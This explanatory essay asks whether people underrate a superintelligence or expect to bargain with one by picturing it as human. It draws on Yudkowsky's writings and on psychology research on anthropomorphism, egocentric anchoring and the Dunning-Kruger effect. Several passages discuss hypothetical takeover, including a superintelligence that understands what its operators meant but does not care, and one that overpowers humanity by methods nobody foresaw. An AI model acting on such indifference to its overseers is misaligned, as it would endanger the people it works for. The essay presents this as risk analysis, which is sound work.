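# Judging superintelligence by human standards: why people discount the danger or expect to bargain

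## The claim and where it came from

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. None exists yet. People who worry about one often also claim that most of us mistakenly imagine such a machine as a kind of human. They think someone who pictures a very clever colleague will underrate what the machine could do, and someone who pictures a trading partner or a rival power will expect to strike a deal with it.

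This habit is usually called anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, motives or ways of thinking to something that is not human. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) treats it as a tendency that varies with circumstances and names three things that drive it: how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, how much a person wants to explain what the thing is doing, and how much that person wants company. Anthropomorphism is not wrong by definition, and someone who attributes fear to a dog is probably right. Calling it an error requires knowing what the nonhuman thing is like, and nobody knows what a superintelligence would be like.

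Mechanomorphism is a rarer word for the opposite stereotype. In writing about AI, it means assuming that a machine must be rigid, literal and uncreative. Scholars of animals use the word differently. Karlsson's *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* uses it for the habit of attributing mechanical properties to things that are not mechanical, such as describing a living animal as if it were clockwork. An AI is a machine, so with AI the mistake can only be assuming that it fits the stereotype.

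### From reassurance to warning

The claim comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute's later warnings rest on an older idea, the "intelligence explosion". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to improve themselves. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues took from him the idea of a process that quickly leaves human intelligence far behind.

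In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a proposal for designing a benevolent AI, Yudkowsky (2001) called anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists". He argued that humans evolved to make automatic assumptions about other minds, which are accurate only for human minds. Our ancestors never met any other kind of intelligence, so we have no mechanism for turning these assumptions off when a mind is not human.

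Yudkowsky's example was a punch on the nose. A human hits back, or has to make an effort not to. Yudkowsky went through what a young AI would need to work out to respond the same way. At first it might conclude only that it should not stand in that spot again. With more knowledge of people, it could infer that the blow was deliberate. It would then have to work out that the attacker meant to harm *it*, rather than its memory chips or the city traffic it manages, and that the two of them were opponents, as in a chess game. Even then it would need a reason to think that hitting back would help, which would require knowing that humans attack less when they expect a blow in return. Humans skip all of this because evolution gave them the reflex, and he argued that such complex reflexes do not appear in source code by themselves.

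He treated other human motives the same way. Selfishness, meaning a set of goals arranged around "I", was in his account something evolution had added, and a mind without it would not be missing a part. Resentment and rebellion came from tribal politics. On reciprocity he was more careful. Among approximate equals, any intelligent agent has reason to stay on good terms with those who can help or hurt it, whatever its goals happen to be. So an AI near the human level would find alliance useful. Human friendship also lasts through periods when it brings no advantage, and Yudkowsky thought that part would be absent unless programmers put it there. Once AIs could physically wipe out humanity, the merely useful alliance would lapse. (Economists' reasons for trading with weaker parties complicate this.)

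In 2001 Yudkowsky was mostly arguing against fear of AI. Others expected AIs to turn selfish, resent their makers and revolt. He replied that these were human failings that an engineer need not build in, and he counted this among the few reasons a friendly AI was possible at all. So even if people do project themselves onto AI, they could fear it either too much or too little.

His argument also assumed an AI that programmers write more or less from scratch. He allowed that such an AI would probably have read Internet archives and found countless hints there that humans fight back. Today's language models learn from human writing in bulk, which gives them much more than hints. The inference from "evolution did not make it" to "it has no humanlike motives" is therefore weaker for them than for the AI he had in mind.

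Yudkowsky turned to the danger of AI in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter for an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. By then he thought the greatest danger of AI was that people conclude too early that they understand it. He offered two accounts of how they go wrong, which are more distinct than they appear.

Humans predict each other through empathy, by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works because all humans share the same basic machinery. When they apply this method to other kinds of minds, they still get an answer, but no sign that it may be wrong. Yudkowsky's example was the pulp magazine cover on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never reasoned that giant insects desire women. The artist found the woman attractive and painted this as a property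 of hers that any creature would notice. One might reply that advanced aliens would re-engineer themselves to like soft skin, but this assumes that they would want to, which again projects a human preference onto them. In Yudkowsky's picture, humans fill a tiny corner of the space of possible minds, so an intelligent mind need not be like ours.

The other account is that the word "intelligence" makes people think of differences between humans, such as a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire with one of 120. Intelligence then looks like one asset among several, and less powerful than a gun or money. Yudkowsky replied that guns and money exist because of the intelligence that separates humans from mice, and that the whole range from village idiot to Einstein is a small dot on a much longer line. This mistake doesn't depend on empathy, since a person could be careful not to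 assume that an AI has human motives and still take "superintelligent" to mean "very good at chess". Yudkowsky added that the mistake hides potential benefits as much as potential harms.

He also challenged his own allies. Going from "a powerful AI could wipe out humanity" to "it will" requires a premise about the AI's goals, and he thought people kept leaving it out.

### The supercomputer experiment

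In 2008, Yudkowsky relied on one experiment to support the claim that people anthropomorphize without knowing it. Some of the experiment's subjects were judging an imaginary superintelligence.

In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, Barrett and Keil (1996) studied people's ideas of God. They played students short stories and then asked whether certain statements had been in them. In one story, God rescues a boy from a river while answering another prayer elsewhere. The story did not say that God had *just finished* answering the other prayer, so a student who remembered hearing this had added the assumption that God does one thing at a time. Students got 38.8% of such items right, compared with 86.2% of ordinary factual items. Yet on a questionnaire, nearly all of them agreed that God can do several mental things at once.

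Another 15 students heard the stories with God replaced by "Uncomp", a supercomputer of the year 4093. Its sensors cover every square centimetre of the earth, it has no central processor or particular location, and it can act in many places at once. Fourteen of the 15 made no mistakes in a quiz on this description. They then got 49.1% of the key items right, compared with 81.5% of the ordinary ones. Some remembered Uncomp moving about, although the description ruled that out.

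This partly supports Yudkowsky. People can accept that a machine's mind is nothing like theirs and still follow a story about it as if it were a person in one place doing one job. The errors the test could detect also fit the claim, since they all reduced the machine's powers to a human level.

But the group was small, and the right answer to every key item was "no", so a habit of agreeing would have lowered the score. Barrett and Keil checked for this habit by having people retell stories in their own words, but they used only stories about God. They also suspected that Uncomp was too new and complicated for students to keep in mind while listening. Their second study gives that suspicion some support. Readers had the stories in front of them, unlimited time, and written descriptions of three invented beings with God-like powers. Corrected for mistakes on ordinary items, their accuracy was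 92.5%, compared with 59.9% for the Uncomp listeners. Barrett and Keil concluded that under such conditions anthropomorphism "can be nearly erased". Yudkowsky did not report this result. It matters because an analyst writing about superintelligence at a desk is closer to the readers than to the listeners, and so may be less likely to make the mistake. But the text and extra time were not enough on their own, since people who read the same stories about God reached only 62.2%.

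Later research on religion fits the pattern. A review by Heiphetz, Lane and colleagues (2016) found that adults explicitly distinguish supernatural minds from human ones, but do so much less in their implicit responses. Barlev and colleagues (2019) discuss the suggestion that people first form their ideas of extraordinary beings by borrowing the concept of a person. None of this research addresses motives or bargaining, and Barrett and Keil's items dealt with location, attention and the senses.

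### Adding the machine stereotype

The latest version of the claim appears in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They treat the stereotypes of AI as a human and AI as a machine as equally bad guides, and they reject arguments for their own conclusion that rest on either. Some people expect AIs to turn on humanity out of anger at unpaid work. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a machine can be highly intelligent without the circuitry that produces vengefulness in humans. Others imagine an AI that keeps doing its task until everyone is dead, never knowing that people wanted something else. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this describes a runaway lawnmower. They think a system good at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators meant, and they fear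 that it would not care.

They trace both mistakes to one assumption, that any mind that works must work like a human one. Anthropomorphizers see that the machine works and conclude that it is humanlike, while mechanomorphizers see that it is not humanlike and conclude that it cannot work. Their main example is Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him. They suppose he expected a computer to play like a human without the inspired moves, though they acknowledge that this is a guess.

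Overrating a chatbot can count as anthropomorphism and underrating it as mechanomorphism, so the two labels together can explain almost any bad forecast after the event. The claim is testable only if its proponents specify beforehand who will err, about what, and in which direction.

### Four claims in one

Taken apart, it contains four assertions that evidence could count against:

- People model other minds on their own, starting from what they themselves would think and adjusting too little.
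- People cannot see how far a superior mind exceeds them.
- People infer what an AI can do from what humans find hard.
- People expect an AI to have human motives, including a readiness to return favours and keep bargains.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, and not all of them imply that people will be complacent. People who model other minds on their own may overrate a weak program as well as underrate a strong one. Judging programs by what humans find difficult can also lead to either error, since a program that wins at chess can seem brilliant at everything and one that fails a child's puzzle can seem completely stupid. Expecting human motives can lead people to hope for a bargain or fear a revolt. Only the claim about superior minds predicts underestimation by itself. A good experiment on, say, how people guess each other's opinions therefore supports the conclusion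 about superintelligence much less than its prominence in these arguments suggests.

### Measuring an error without the right answer

Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), written for the same Oxford volume, defines "bias" as psychologists do, as a systematic error produced by quick methods of thought that give good approximate answers in many cases. One of his examples shows what it takes to demonstrate a bias. Alpert and Raiffa asked people a total of 1,000 general-knowledge questions and had them give ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value. Well-calibrated people would have missed about 20, but these people missed 426. The finding is solid because every answer could be looked up.

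Yudkowsky's own rule was that before accusing people of a psychological error, one must first refute their factual errors. If there are none, he asked, "what matters the psychology?" He warned that every uncomfortable truth will seem to match some bias, and noted that there was not yet any experimental literature specifically on the psychology of existential risks. Under his rule, a human tendency to anthropomorphize cannot by itself show that people underrate superintelligence. That requires a separate argument about what the machine would be like, since nobody can look up what it would do.

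Barrett and Keil avoided the difficulty by inventing Uncomp and stipulating what was true of it. Their method tests whether people can keep a description in mind, but it doesn't show whether the description resembles anything that will ever exist. The rest of the evidence comes from stand-ins for superintelligence.

Judgements of other people can be checked most reliably, because a researcher can ask the person being judged what they really thought, or score them on a test. Such studies can show that people lean on their own point of view or fail to recognise greater skill. But both people are human, and one's own mind is a fairly good guide to another human's. Applying the result to a machine requires assuming that the error grows as minds become less alike. The error might instead shrink if strangeness makes people more cautious. Consistent with this, the students in Barrett and Keil's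 study anthropomorphized the unfamiliar Uncomp less than the familiar God.

Researchers can test people's judgments of current AI by asking them which questions a model will get right, then running the model. In narrow fields such as chess, people can even be asked to judge a system more capable than they are. These studies are limited as evidence about superintelligence because current systems are not superintelligent across the board and have learned a great deal from human writing. The systems also change quickly, so a study may measure little more than people's unfamiliarity with one year's chatbot.

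Old forecasts come closest to the real question, since they were serious predictions about machines that did not yet exist, and many of them can now be checked. But people repeat a champion's failed boast for decades and soon forget a cautious guess that proved right. Forecasters have also expected too much of AI as well as too little. In 2008 Yudkowsky began with the field's reputation for making huge promises and failing to keep them, and in the companion chapter he admitted to having once put a 90% chance on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, a figure he had come to see as "complete gibberish". A forecast can also fail for reasons unrelated to picturing a machine as a person, such as a wrong guess about the price of computing.

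The stand-ins help least with motives. Experimenters can test whether people expect an AI to repay a kindness and whether today's models actually repay one. But whether that expectation would be wrong for a superintelligence depends on what the system would want and what it would gain by dealing with us, and we can't learn either from studies of human judgement.

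## Using one's own mind to predict another

Psychologists use the term egocentric anchoring for starting from one's own view and adjusting too little. In 2004 Epley, Keysar and colleagues described how this might happen in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*. An observer takes their own view as a first guess at the other person's. They notice a difference, such as a fact the other person hasn't heard, and adjust the guess slightly to allow for it. They keep adjusting until they reach a guess that seems plausible, then stop.

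Stopping at the first plausible answer causes errors. A range of answers would usually seem plausible, and someone who starts from their own view stops at the one closest to it.

### Sarcasm and cola

Epley and colleagues tested this account on students. In one experiment, 70 of them read stories about a man called Tom and heard messages he had left on a friend's answering machine. One message called a comedian hilarious. Some students had read that Tom loved the show and others that he hated it, so they knew whether he was being sarcastic, but the friend did not. One group judged what Tom meant, and another predicted how the friend would take it.

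Scores ran from −1 for sincere to 1 for sarcastic. The story changed the students' own interpretation by 1.13 points and their prediction of the friend's by 0.61. Since the friend would hear the same flat recording either way, the story should not have changed the prediction. The students allowed for the friend's ignorance, but only about half as much as they should have.

Time pressure made a large difference. When 96 students did a yes-or-no version of the task, those with three seconds to answer expected the friend to hear sarcasm in 66% of cases after a negative story and 28% after a positive one. For students told to take their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, a gap small enough to be chance. The hurried students also took longer to predict that the friend would disagree with them (about 1.0 seconds) than to predict agreement (0.8 seconds), which makes sense if predicting disagreement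 takes extra steps.

Offering a reward for accuracy also improved people's predictions. Outside a university dining hall, 61 students tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and guessed what percentage of people could tell them apart without being told. In an earlier test, people had identified them correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. Without a reward, the students' average guess was 64.8%. When the most accurate guesser stood to win a $50 gift certificate, the average was 54.4%.

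The most direct test of the stopping rule used 78 Harvard students. Some estimated what percentage of people would take an e-mail from Tom as sincere, while others gave the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible. For e-mails that Tom meant sincerely, the plausible range was 64% to 78% and the average estimate was 78%. For sarcastic ones, the range was 59% to 73% and the average estimate was 61%. Both estimates were at or near the end of the range that best matched what the students knew about Tom's intent. Epley and colleagues argued that the estimates would have been closer to the middle if people had merely given their own view too much weight.

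In another experiment, 53 students nodded or shook their heads while estimating how many people would hear a hidden message in a Queen song played backwards. Nodding makes people more willing to accept an idea, so it should have made them stop adjusting their estimates sooner. The overall pattern matched this prediction, but neither of the two differences behind it was statistically significant on its own, so the experiment adds little evidence.

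The bias disappeared for the students told to take their time and for those offered a prize, which fits Barrett and Keil's result for readers who had the text in front of them. This is encouraging for anyone who writes about superintelligence slowly and with a stake in being right. But the students knew exactly which fact the other person lacked. Someone imagining a superintelligence may not know which of their own assumptions are specific to humans, and extra time helps only with differences they have noticed.

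### An alien with human tastes

Yudkowsky's example of the pulp-magazine alien that carries off women shows how people can overlook a difference between another mind and their own. The illustrators had clearly thought about how an alien would differ from a human, since they gave it the body of a giant insect, but they still gave it a human man's attraction to women. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* points out that an alien lusting after a pine tree or a bag of pasta would have struck everyone as absurd, and that no cover showed human men carrying off giant bugs.

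Epley and colleagues thought that when people see no clear sign of a different point of view, they assume the other sees what they see and never begin to adjust. On this account, the illustrator made no adjustment at all, rather than too small a one. A reward for accuracy would not have helped unless it also made someone ask why an insect would want a woman.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they are guessing what the illustrators thought. An illustrator might have known that the alien's desires made no sense and painted what sold magazines anyway. So the covers show what unnoticed projection would look like, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens.

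Van Boven, one of the four psychologists behind the 2004 experiments, later proposed with other co-authors that people predict what someone else would feel or want by first estimating how they themselves would react in the other's situation, then adjusting for how the other differs from them. To predict a superintelligence this way, a person would start with a question like "What would I do if I could outthink everyone on Earth?" Nobody has been in that position, so the answer is unreliable even before the person adjusts for the fact that the machine isn't human.

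People who start from their own minds can also adjust too far when predicting another, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect Kasparov did with the IBM computer Deep Blue. He had believed that a computer couldn't see the consequences of changes in pawn structure, so he was stunned in 1996, a year before his defeat, when Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn for a long-term advantage. He was right that Deep Blue lacked his feel for pawns, but wrong to conclude that it couldn't find such a move, which it did by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

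### Why a fluent machine seems like a person

The students were predicting other people. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo named three factors that affect how readily people treat something nonhuman as if it were human: knowledge about humans, the need to predict and the need for company. Each has implications for how people judge a chatbot that speaks fluently.

People know more about humans than about most other things, and they apply this knowledge to anything that reminds them of a human. *Are you looking at me*, Chicago Booth's account of Epley's work, explains that eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger this. A chatbot may have neither, but it can hold a conversation, which until recently only humans could do, so most people probably anthropomorphize it to some extent. People who understand how language models work probably do so less, because they have other knowledge to draw on.

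People who need to predict a confusing thing are more likely to treat it as if it had a mind, because doing so gives them a way to explain it. This tendency should be strongest when a chatbot surprises them and its answers have consequences. Someone who relies on a chatbot for legal advice, and can't tell when it will invent a case, has more reason to wonder what it is "thinking" than someone who uses it to correct spelling. A superintelligence would be an extreme case, since a great deal would depend on it and people would struggle to predict it.

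Lonely people probably see a chatbot as more human than others do, because they need company. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) mention computer scientists who looked for robots that might relieve loneliness, and engineers who rely on anthropomorphism to make machines easier to use. The company that makes a chatbot therefore partly chooses how human it seems.

The theory implies no simple link between a machine's intelligence and how human it seems. A mediocre chatbot with a warm manner should seem more human than a far more capable system that outputs only protein structures. If so, whether people picture a superintelligence as human will depend heavily on how it talks to them.

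### What kind of mind people see

Someone can believe a machine has a mind without believing its mind is like a human's. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, analysed 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, two at a time. The characters included a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God, a robot called Kismet and the respondent. Each survey asked for one kind of comparison, such as which character was more able to feel pain, and together the surveys covered 18 mental capacities.

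The answers fell into two groups, which Gray and colleagues named Experience and Agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, rage, desire and joy, and accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings. Agency included self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication and thought, and accounted for 8%.

God is the only mind on the list that people take to be greater than their own. Respondents rated God high on Agency and low on Experience, but rated ordinary adults, themselves included, high on both, according to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind* (2007). Gray said in the article, "We find it hard to envision God sharing any of our feelings or desires." This counts against the idea that people automatically attribute human feelings to every mind. It doesn't contradict Barrett and Keil, because the survey asked people directly and did not test their memory of a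 story.

The two groups of capacities correlated with different moral judgements. The more Agency respondents saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for Experience). The more Experience they saw in it, the more painful they thought it would be to harm it (0.85, against 0.26 for Agency). People who see an AI as a planner without feelings might therefore blame it for what it does but have no qualms about switching it off.

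Gray and colleagues also found that morality grouped with planning and thought rather than with the emotions. So a person could conceivably expect an AI to keep its promises without believing that it feels anything. But the survey shows only that people tended to rate the same characters higher on both planning and morality, not that they reason this way about machines.

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) disputed this division in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, calling it premature to conclude that people see mental life as having two parts. They suggested that the surveys may have captured how people tell different kinds of beings apart. Their four studies produced three groups, called body, heart and mind, each containing some Experience and some Agency. The three-part division could matter for chatbots. Gray and colleagues count both hunger and joy as Experience, but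 people can easily deny that a program gets hungry, and it is less clear what they will think when it says it is delighted.

### Surveys about language models

In a survey published in 2024, the psychologists Colombatto and Fleming asked 300 US residents about the minds of language models. A majority allowed some possibility that the models are conscious, in the sense of having experiences. People who attributed more consciousness to the models also tended to attribute more related mental states to them.

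Live Science's headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, overstated this finding by turning a willingness to allow some possibility into a belief. The article also reported that the researchers think non-experts don't understand this kind of consciousness as a neuroscientist or psychologist would, so it's unclear what respondents meant by their answers.

More frequent users attributed more consciousness to the models, which is surprising if one expects the illusion to wear off with familiarity. The result doesn't refute the prediction that technical knowledge reduces anthropomorphism, because using a chatbot every day teaches a person little about how it works. People who see a mind in a chatbot may also enjoy it more and so use it more. A single survey can't show whether the use or the belief came first. The University of Waterloo's *AI conscious most people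 say yes* lists as questions for future research whether the same people change their minds over time and whether the answers differ between countries.

In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, the company's internal chatbot, was sentient, because it could discuss emotions, morality and its own awareness. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review that also covers language models, uses the case to show that even experts can mistake fluent talk for experience. The case involves only one engineer, and Google rejected his claim.

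*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey on what in a conversation gives people the impression that a model is conscious. Apparent knowledge mattered less than emotional expression and signs that the model was reflecting on its own thinking, such as admitting that it might be wrong. This supports the suspicion that manner counts for more than ability. But the same signs made some respondents see more consciousness and others less, so an average across respondents hides opposite reactions. Those who saw less may have taken the display of feeling as evidence of imitation.

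People might also project more than consciousness onto a machine. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* had participants rate ChatGPT on ten items related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and ten related to experience, such as guilt, fear and resentment. Separating the two is useful because the error Yudkowsky warned about concerns motives, and someone who thinks only that ChatGPT can plan has not made that error.

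### Predicting a mind greater than one's own

In the experiments by Epley and colleagues, the students usually knew something that the other person didn't, and had to imagine not knowing it. They never had to predict anyone who knew more than they did, as people would with a superintelligence. Although people can set aside a fact with some effort, they can't work through an idea that is beyond them. If they also anchor on themselves when predicting a superintelligence, they will probably underrate it, but none of these experiments tested that.

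People may not start from themselves. Epley and colleagues expected people to anchor on their own view only when it seems a reasonable place to begin. They suggested that a logger who wants to know what environmentalists think probably consults a mental picture of environmentalists. Opponents in a dispute tend to overestimate how much they differ from each other. Someone who imagines a superintelligence might likewise start from a stock picture of a cold machine from films, and overestimate how alien a superintelligence would be. Talking with a friendly chatbot probably makes people more likely to use themselves as the model, while the word "superintelligence" may bring the stock picture to mind.

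The surveys of language models don't settle this, because respondents had little reason to think those systems were superior to them in general. They also don't measure fear or complacency, since a person can believe that ChatGPT has feelings and still think it harmless. Other experiments are needed to find out whether people assume that an AI finds the same things difficult as they do, or returns favours as they do. Even the ratings of God are a doubtful guide, because most of the respondents were at least moderately religious, and believers have usually been taught how God differs from a human.

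## Recognising ability greater than one's own

In *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015), the psychologist David Dunning argues that people often don't notice when someone's ability exceeds their own. He calls this the problem of the "flawed evaluator". Most people who judge expertise have gaps in their own, so they overlook their own incompetence and also fail to recognise genius in others. People who can't follow a superior mind's reasoning may therefore also fail to notice that it is superior, which would have been a reason to take it seriously.

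Suppose a student marks someone else's logic test without an answer key, so she can only compare it with her own answers. She gives a mark where the two papers agree and assumes that the other student made a mistake where they differ. If the other student was right, she has marked a correct answer as an error.

Say the test has 20 questions with five options each, and she got 13 right. She marks other papers against her own answers, so she would give full marks only to a copy of her own paper. A perfect paper matches hers only on the 13 questions she got right, so she gives it 13. A student who guessed at random would get about 4 right and would also match her on about 4, however good or bad her own answers were. Her mark for the guesser is therefore about right, but her mark for the perfect paper is seven too low.

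Dunning described very similar results in SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, an interview. His lab tested people's logical reasoning, then showed them tests that other students had completed and asked them to estimate how many questions each student got right. Everyone spotted the student with about 4 right out of 20, but they thought a student with all 20 right was average and had scored 12 or 13. Offering up to $50 for correct estimates made no difference. Money had helped the cola tasters studied by Epley and colleagues, who knew exactly what to allow for, whereas Dunning's subjects didn't know there was anything to correct.

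Dunning and his co-author Jeremy Cone call this the "Cassandra quandary", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. The evidence is less solid than one would like, because Dunning gave no sample sizes in the interview and his *Vita* (2025) lists no paper with Cone from 2015 to August 2025. The older study that started this research is much better documented.

### Weak students marking other people's work

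Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. Some weeks later, the 17 students in the bottom quarter and the 19 in the top quarter came back to grade five of their classmates' tests. The grades the weak students gave correlated with the real scores at 0.37 on average, against 0.66 for the strong students. The weak students were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the strong ones by about 1.8.

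So the weak students were worse judges, but they could still tell good papers from bad ones to some extent. These error figures treat a grade that is too high the same as one that is too low, so they don't show whether the weak students underrated the best papers, which is the mistake that would matter with a superintelligence.

In another of Kruger and Dunning's studies, 45 students averaged 12.9 out of 20 on a logic test. If Dunning's later subjects were about as good, and marked other people's tests against their own answers, they would have given a perfect paper about 13. That is close to what he reported, though the match could be a coincidence.

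After the grading, Kruger and Dunning showed the students their own grammar tests again and asked them to re-rate themselves. The weak students did not lower their self-ratings, even though they had just seen better papers than their own, while the strong students raised theirs. Kruger and Dunning think the strong students had assumed their classmates would give the same correct answers. This looks like egocentric anchoring, except that it led able people to overrate weaker ones.

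### What the critics dispute

The 1999 paper is famous for a different finding, about how people judge themselves. In the logic study, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but thought they were at the 62nd. Those in the top quarter scored at the 86th and guessed the 68th. Kruger and Dunning concluded that weak students lack the skill they need to see their own mistakes. Psychologists now call this pattern the Dunning–Kruger effect.

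Critics reply that two ordinary causes could produce most of this pattern. The first is regression to the mean. When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, so the lowest scorers will usually guess higher than they scored. The second is that most people think they are better than average.

If students knew nothing about their own ability and all guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, at about the 12th, would overestimate their rank by 53 points. The top quarter, at about the 88th, would underestimate theirs by 23. The real errors were 50 and 18. These two causes can therefore produce errors close to the real ones even when all students are equally unable to judge their own ability.

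Kruger and Dunning anticipated the point about regression and answered that the bottom students' errors were nearly four times as large as the top students', which regression alone would not produce. But a general habit of guessing high produces that imbalance. Fortune (2023) added that percentile rankings exaggerate the bottom group's error. When Kruger and Dunning instead asked students how many questions they had answered correctly, the top and bottom groups both guessed about 14. The top group actually averaged 16.9 and the bottom group 9.6, so the bottom group still overestimated its score by about four.

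Their better answer was an experiment in which 140 students tried ten puzzles. Each puzzle showed four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other". The student had to say which cards to turn over to test the rule (here, the A and the 4). Students in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 puzzles on average but thought they had solved 5.5.

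Kruger and Dunning then gave a randomly chosen half of the students a short training packet on this kind of logic. The weak students who read it lowered their estimate from 5.3 puzzles to 1.0, while those who did an unrelated task raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Regression can't easily explain this, because both groups had done equally badly and only the trained group lowered its estimate. Learning the right method let people see that their earlier answers were wrong.

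Weak performers tend to overrate themselves. Many critics accept this and dispute only the explanation, according to Wikipedia's *Dunning–Kruger effect*. In a 2025 talk, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (2026), Dunning replied that there are established ways to correct for statistical noise and that other researchers have examined the effect with those methods in mind.

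The dispute barely affects the grading study, since those students were judging other people's answers. Luck on the original grammar test would have put some able students in the weak group and some weak ones in the strong group, making the difference between the groups look smaller than it was. The study's main weakness is that only 36 people took part, and the difference between the two correlations was barely statistically significant. It is also not very surprising that people who don't know grammar are bad at grading it.

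### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, saw a similar difficulty in fiction, where an author can't write out the thoughts of a character much cleverer than the author. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an online chapter on machine intelligence, suggests this as one reason why AIs in films are usually about as clever as people. The chapter's only answer to how a superintelligent machine would solve some particular problem is "I'm not smart enough to know."

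Yudkowsky makes the same point with chess. If a club player could predict every move Garry Kasparov would make, the club player could play those moves and be as good as Kasparov. So anyone worse than Kasparov must fail to predict some of his moves. Yet a club player can still predict, with great confidence, that Kasparov will win.

A club player can't predict every move Kasparov makes. The player will foresee many of them, such as recapturing a piece, but will probably miss the ones that decide the game.

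Predicting that the better player will win also requires knowing what that player is trying to do. The club player knows this about Kasparov because the rules of chess define winning, but no such rules define what a superintelligence would want. The game must also leave room for skill, since a careful adult can draw at noughts and crosses against an opponent of unlimited intelligence, and no grandmaster can checkmate with only a king.

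People who doubt that an AI could overpower humanity often ask how exactly it would do so. If Yudkowsky is right, failing to answer doesn't show that it couldn't, since the machine might use a method that neither side has thought of. But people can use "it would find a way" to defend any claim about a superintelligence's powers, including false ones, so anyone who relies on it still has to give a reason to think a way exists.

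Deanna Caputo and Dunning used Boggle, a game of finding words in a grid of letters, to test how well people estimate the number of options they haven't thought of (Dunning 2011, *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*). Participants spent three minutes on each of three grids. On average they thought they had missed 18 words, but they had missed 154. Their guesses were not reliably related to the true number. After seeing the full lists, they thought less of their own skill. In a follow-up study, people bet less money on beating another student once they knew what they had missed.

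The Boggle players had only three minutes, and many of the words they missed may have been obscure (Dunning's sample grid contains "knop" and "jink"). Still, this result bears more directly on superintelligence than the self-ratings do. The players had little idea how many words they had missed, and someone who lists the ways a cleverer opponent could win is also working only from the options they thought of.

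### How far ahead is the winner?

A player who keeps losing knows that the opponent is better, but may have no idea how much better. Chess ratings make this easy to work out. Under the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, D is −400, so the power of ten is 10 and the expected score is 1/11, or about 9 points in 100 games. The last column of the table assumes that no game is drawn.

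| Opponent's lead in rating points | Expected points in 100 games | Chance of losing all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9.1 | below 0.01% |
| 800 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1,200 | 0.1 | 90% |

Someone who loses 100 games in a row can be almost certain that the opponent is more than 400 rating points stronger. They will find it much harder to tell whether the lead is 800 or 1,200, because a clean sweep is common in both cases. Yet if those two opponents played each other 100 times, the stronger would expect to score about 91 out of 100.

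This happens even without bias, because a humble loser who accepts every result still lacks the information to judge how able the winner is. Exams have the same limit, since two people who both get full marks may differ enormously in ability.

Chess ratings let a beginner see how much stronger the world's best players are without having to judge their play. The best players play each other and slightly weaker opponents, and similar games link the ratings all the way down to the beginner's. People could compare a superintelligence with other AIs in the same way. This would give them a number for how far ahead it was at a given task, though they might struggle to say what the number meant for them. The rating formula is also less reliable for very large gaps, where upsets are so rare that few games can test it.

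### Judging by results

Kruger and Dunning accepted that people can sometimes recognise greater skill. They doubted that many of their readers would challenge Michael Jordan at basketball. They also described a golfer who watches their partner drive the ball 250 yards down the fairway, then hits their own onto the bonnet of a parked car and easily recognises that the partner is better.

In their account, people are most likely to miss superior ability where judging a skill takes the same knowledge as using it. Grammar is like this, but many other skills aren't. An art appraiser can judge calligraphy without the steady hand to produce it. Someone who can't pick a lock can see that it is open, and someone who would never have found "knop" in a Boggle grid can look it up in a dictionary. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a simple program check every step. Readers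 who don't understand the proof can then rely on it, as long as they trust the program and know what statement it has checked.

People could learn that a machine outperforms them even if they don't understand how, as long as its work leads to results they can check. They should find this out quickly in mathematics, programming and games.

Greater ability will be harder to recognise in other fields. Dunning thinks people claim expertise they lack only when they have enough scraps of knowledge to put together a plausible answer. Hardly anyone would volunteer to perform a triple bypass, but many football fans think they could manage their team better than its manager. Politics, persuasion and long-term strategy seem more like football management than heart surgery, because everyone has some experience of them, and results come late and have many possible causes. If the flawed evaluator leads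 people to underrate a superintelligence, it will probably do so in these fields.

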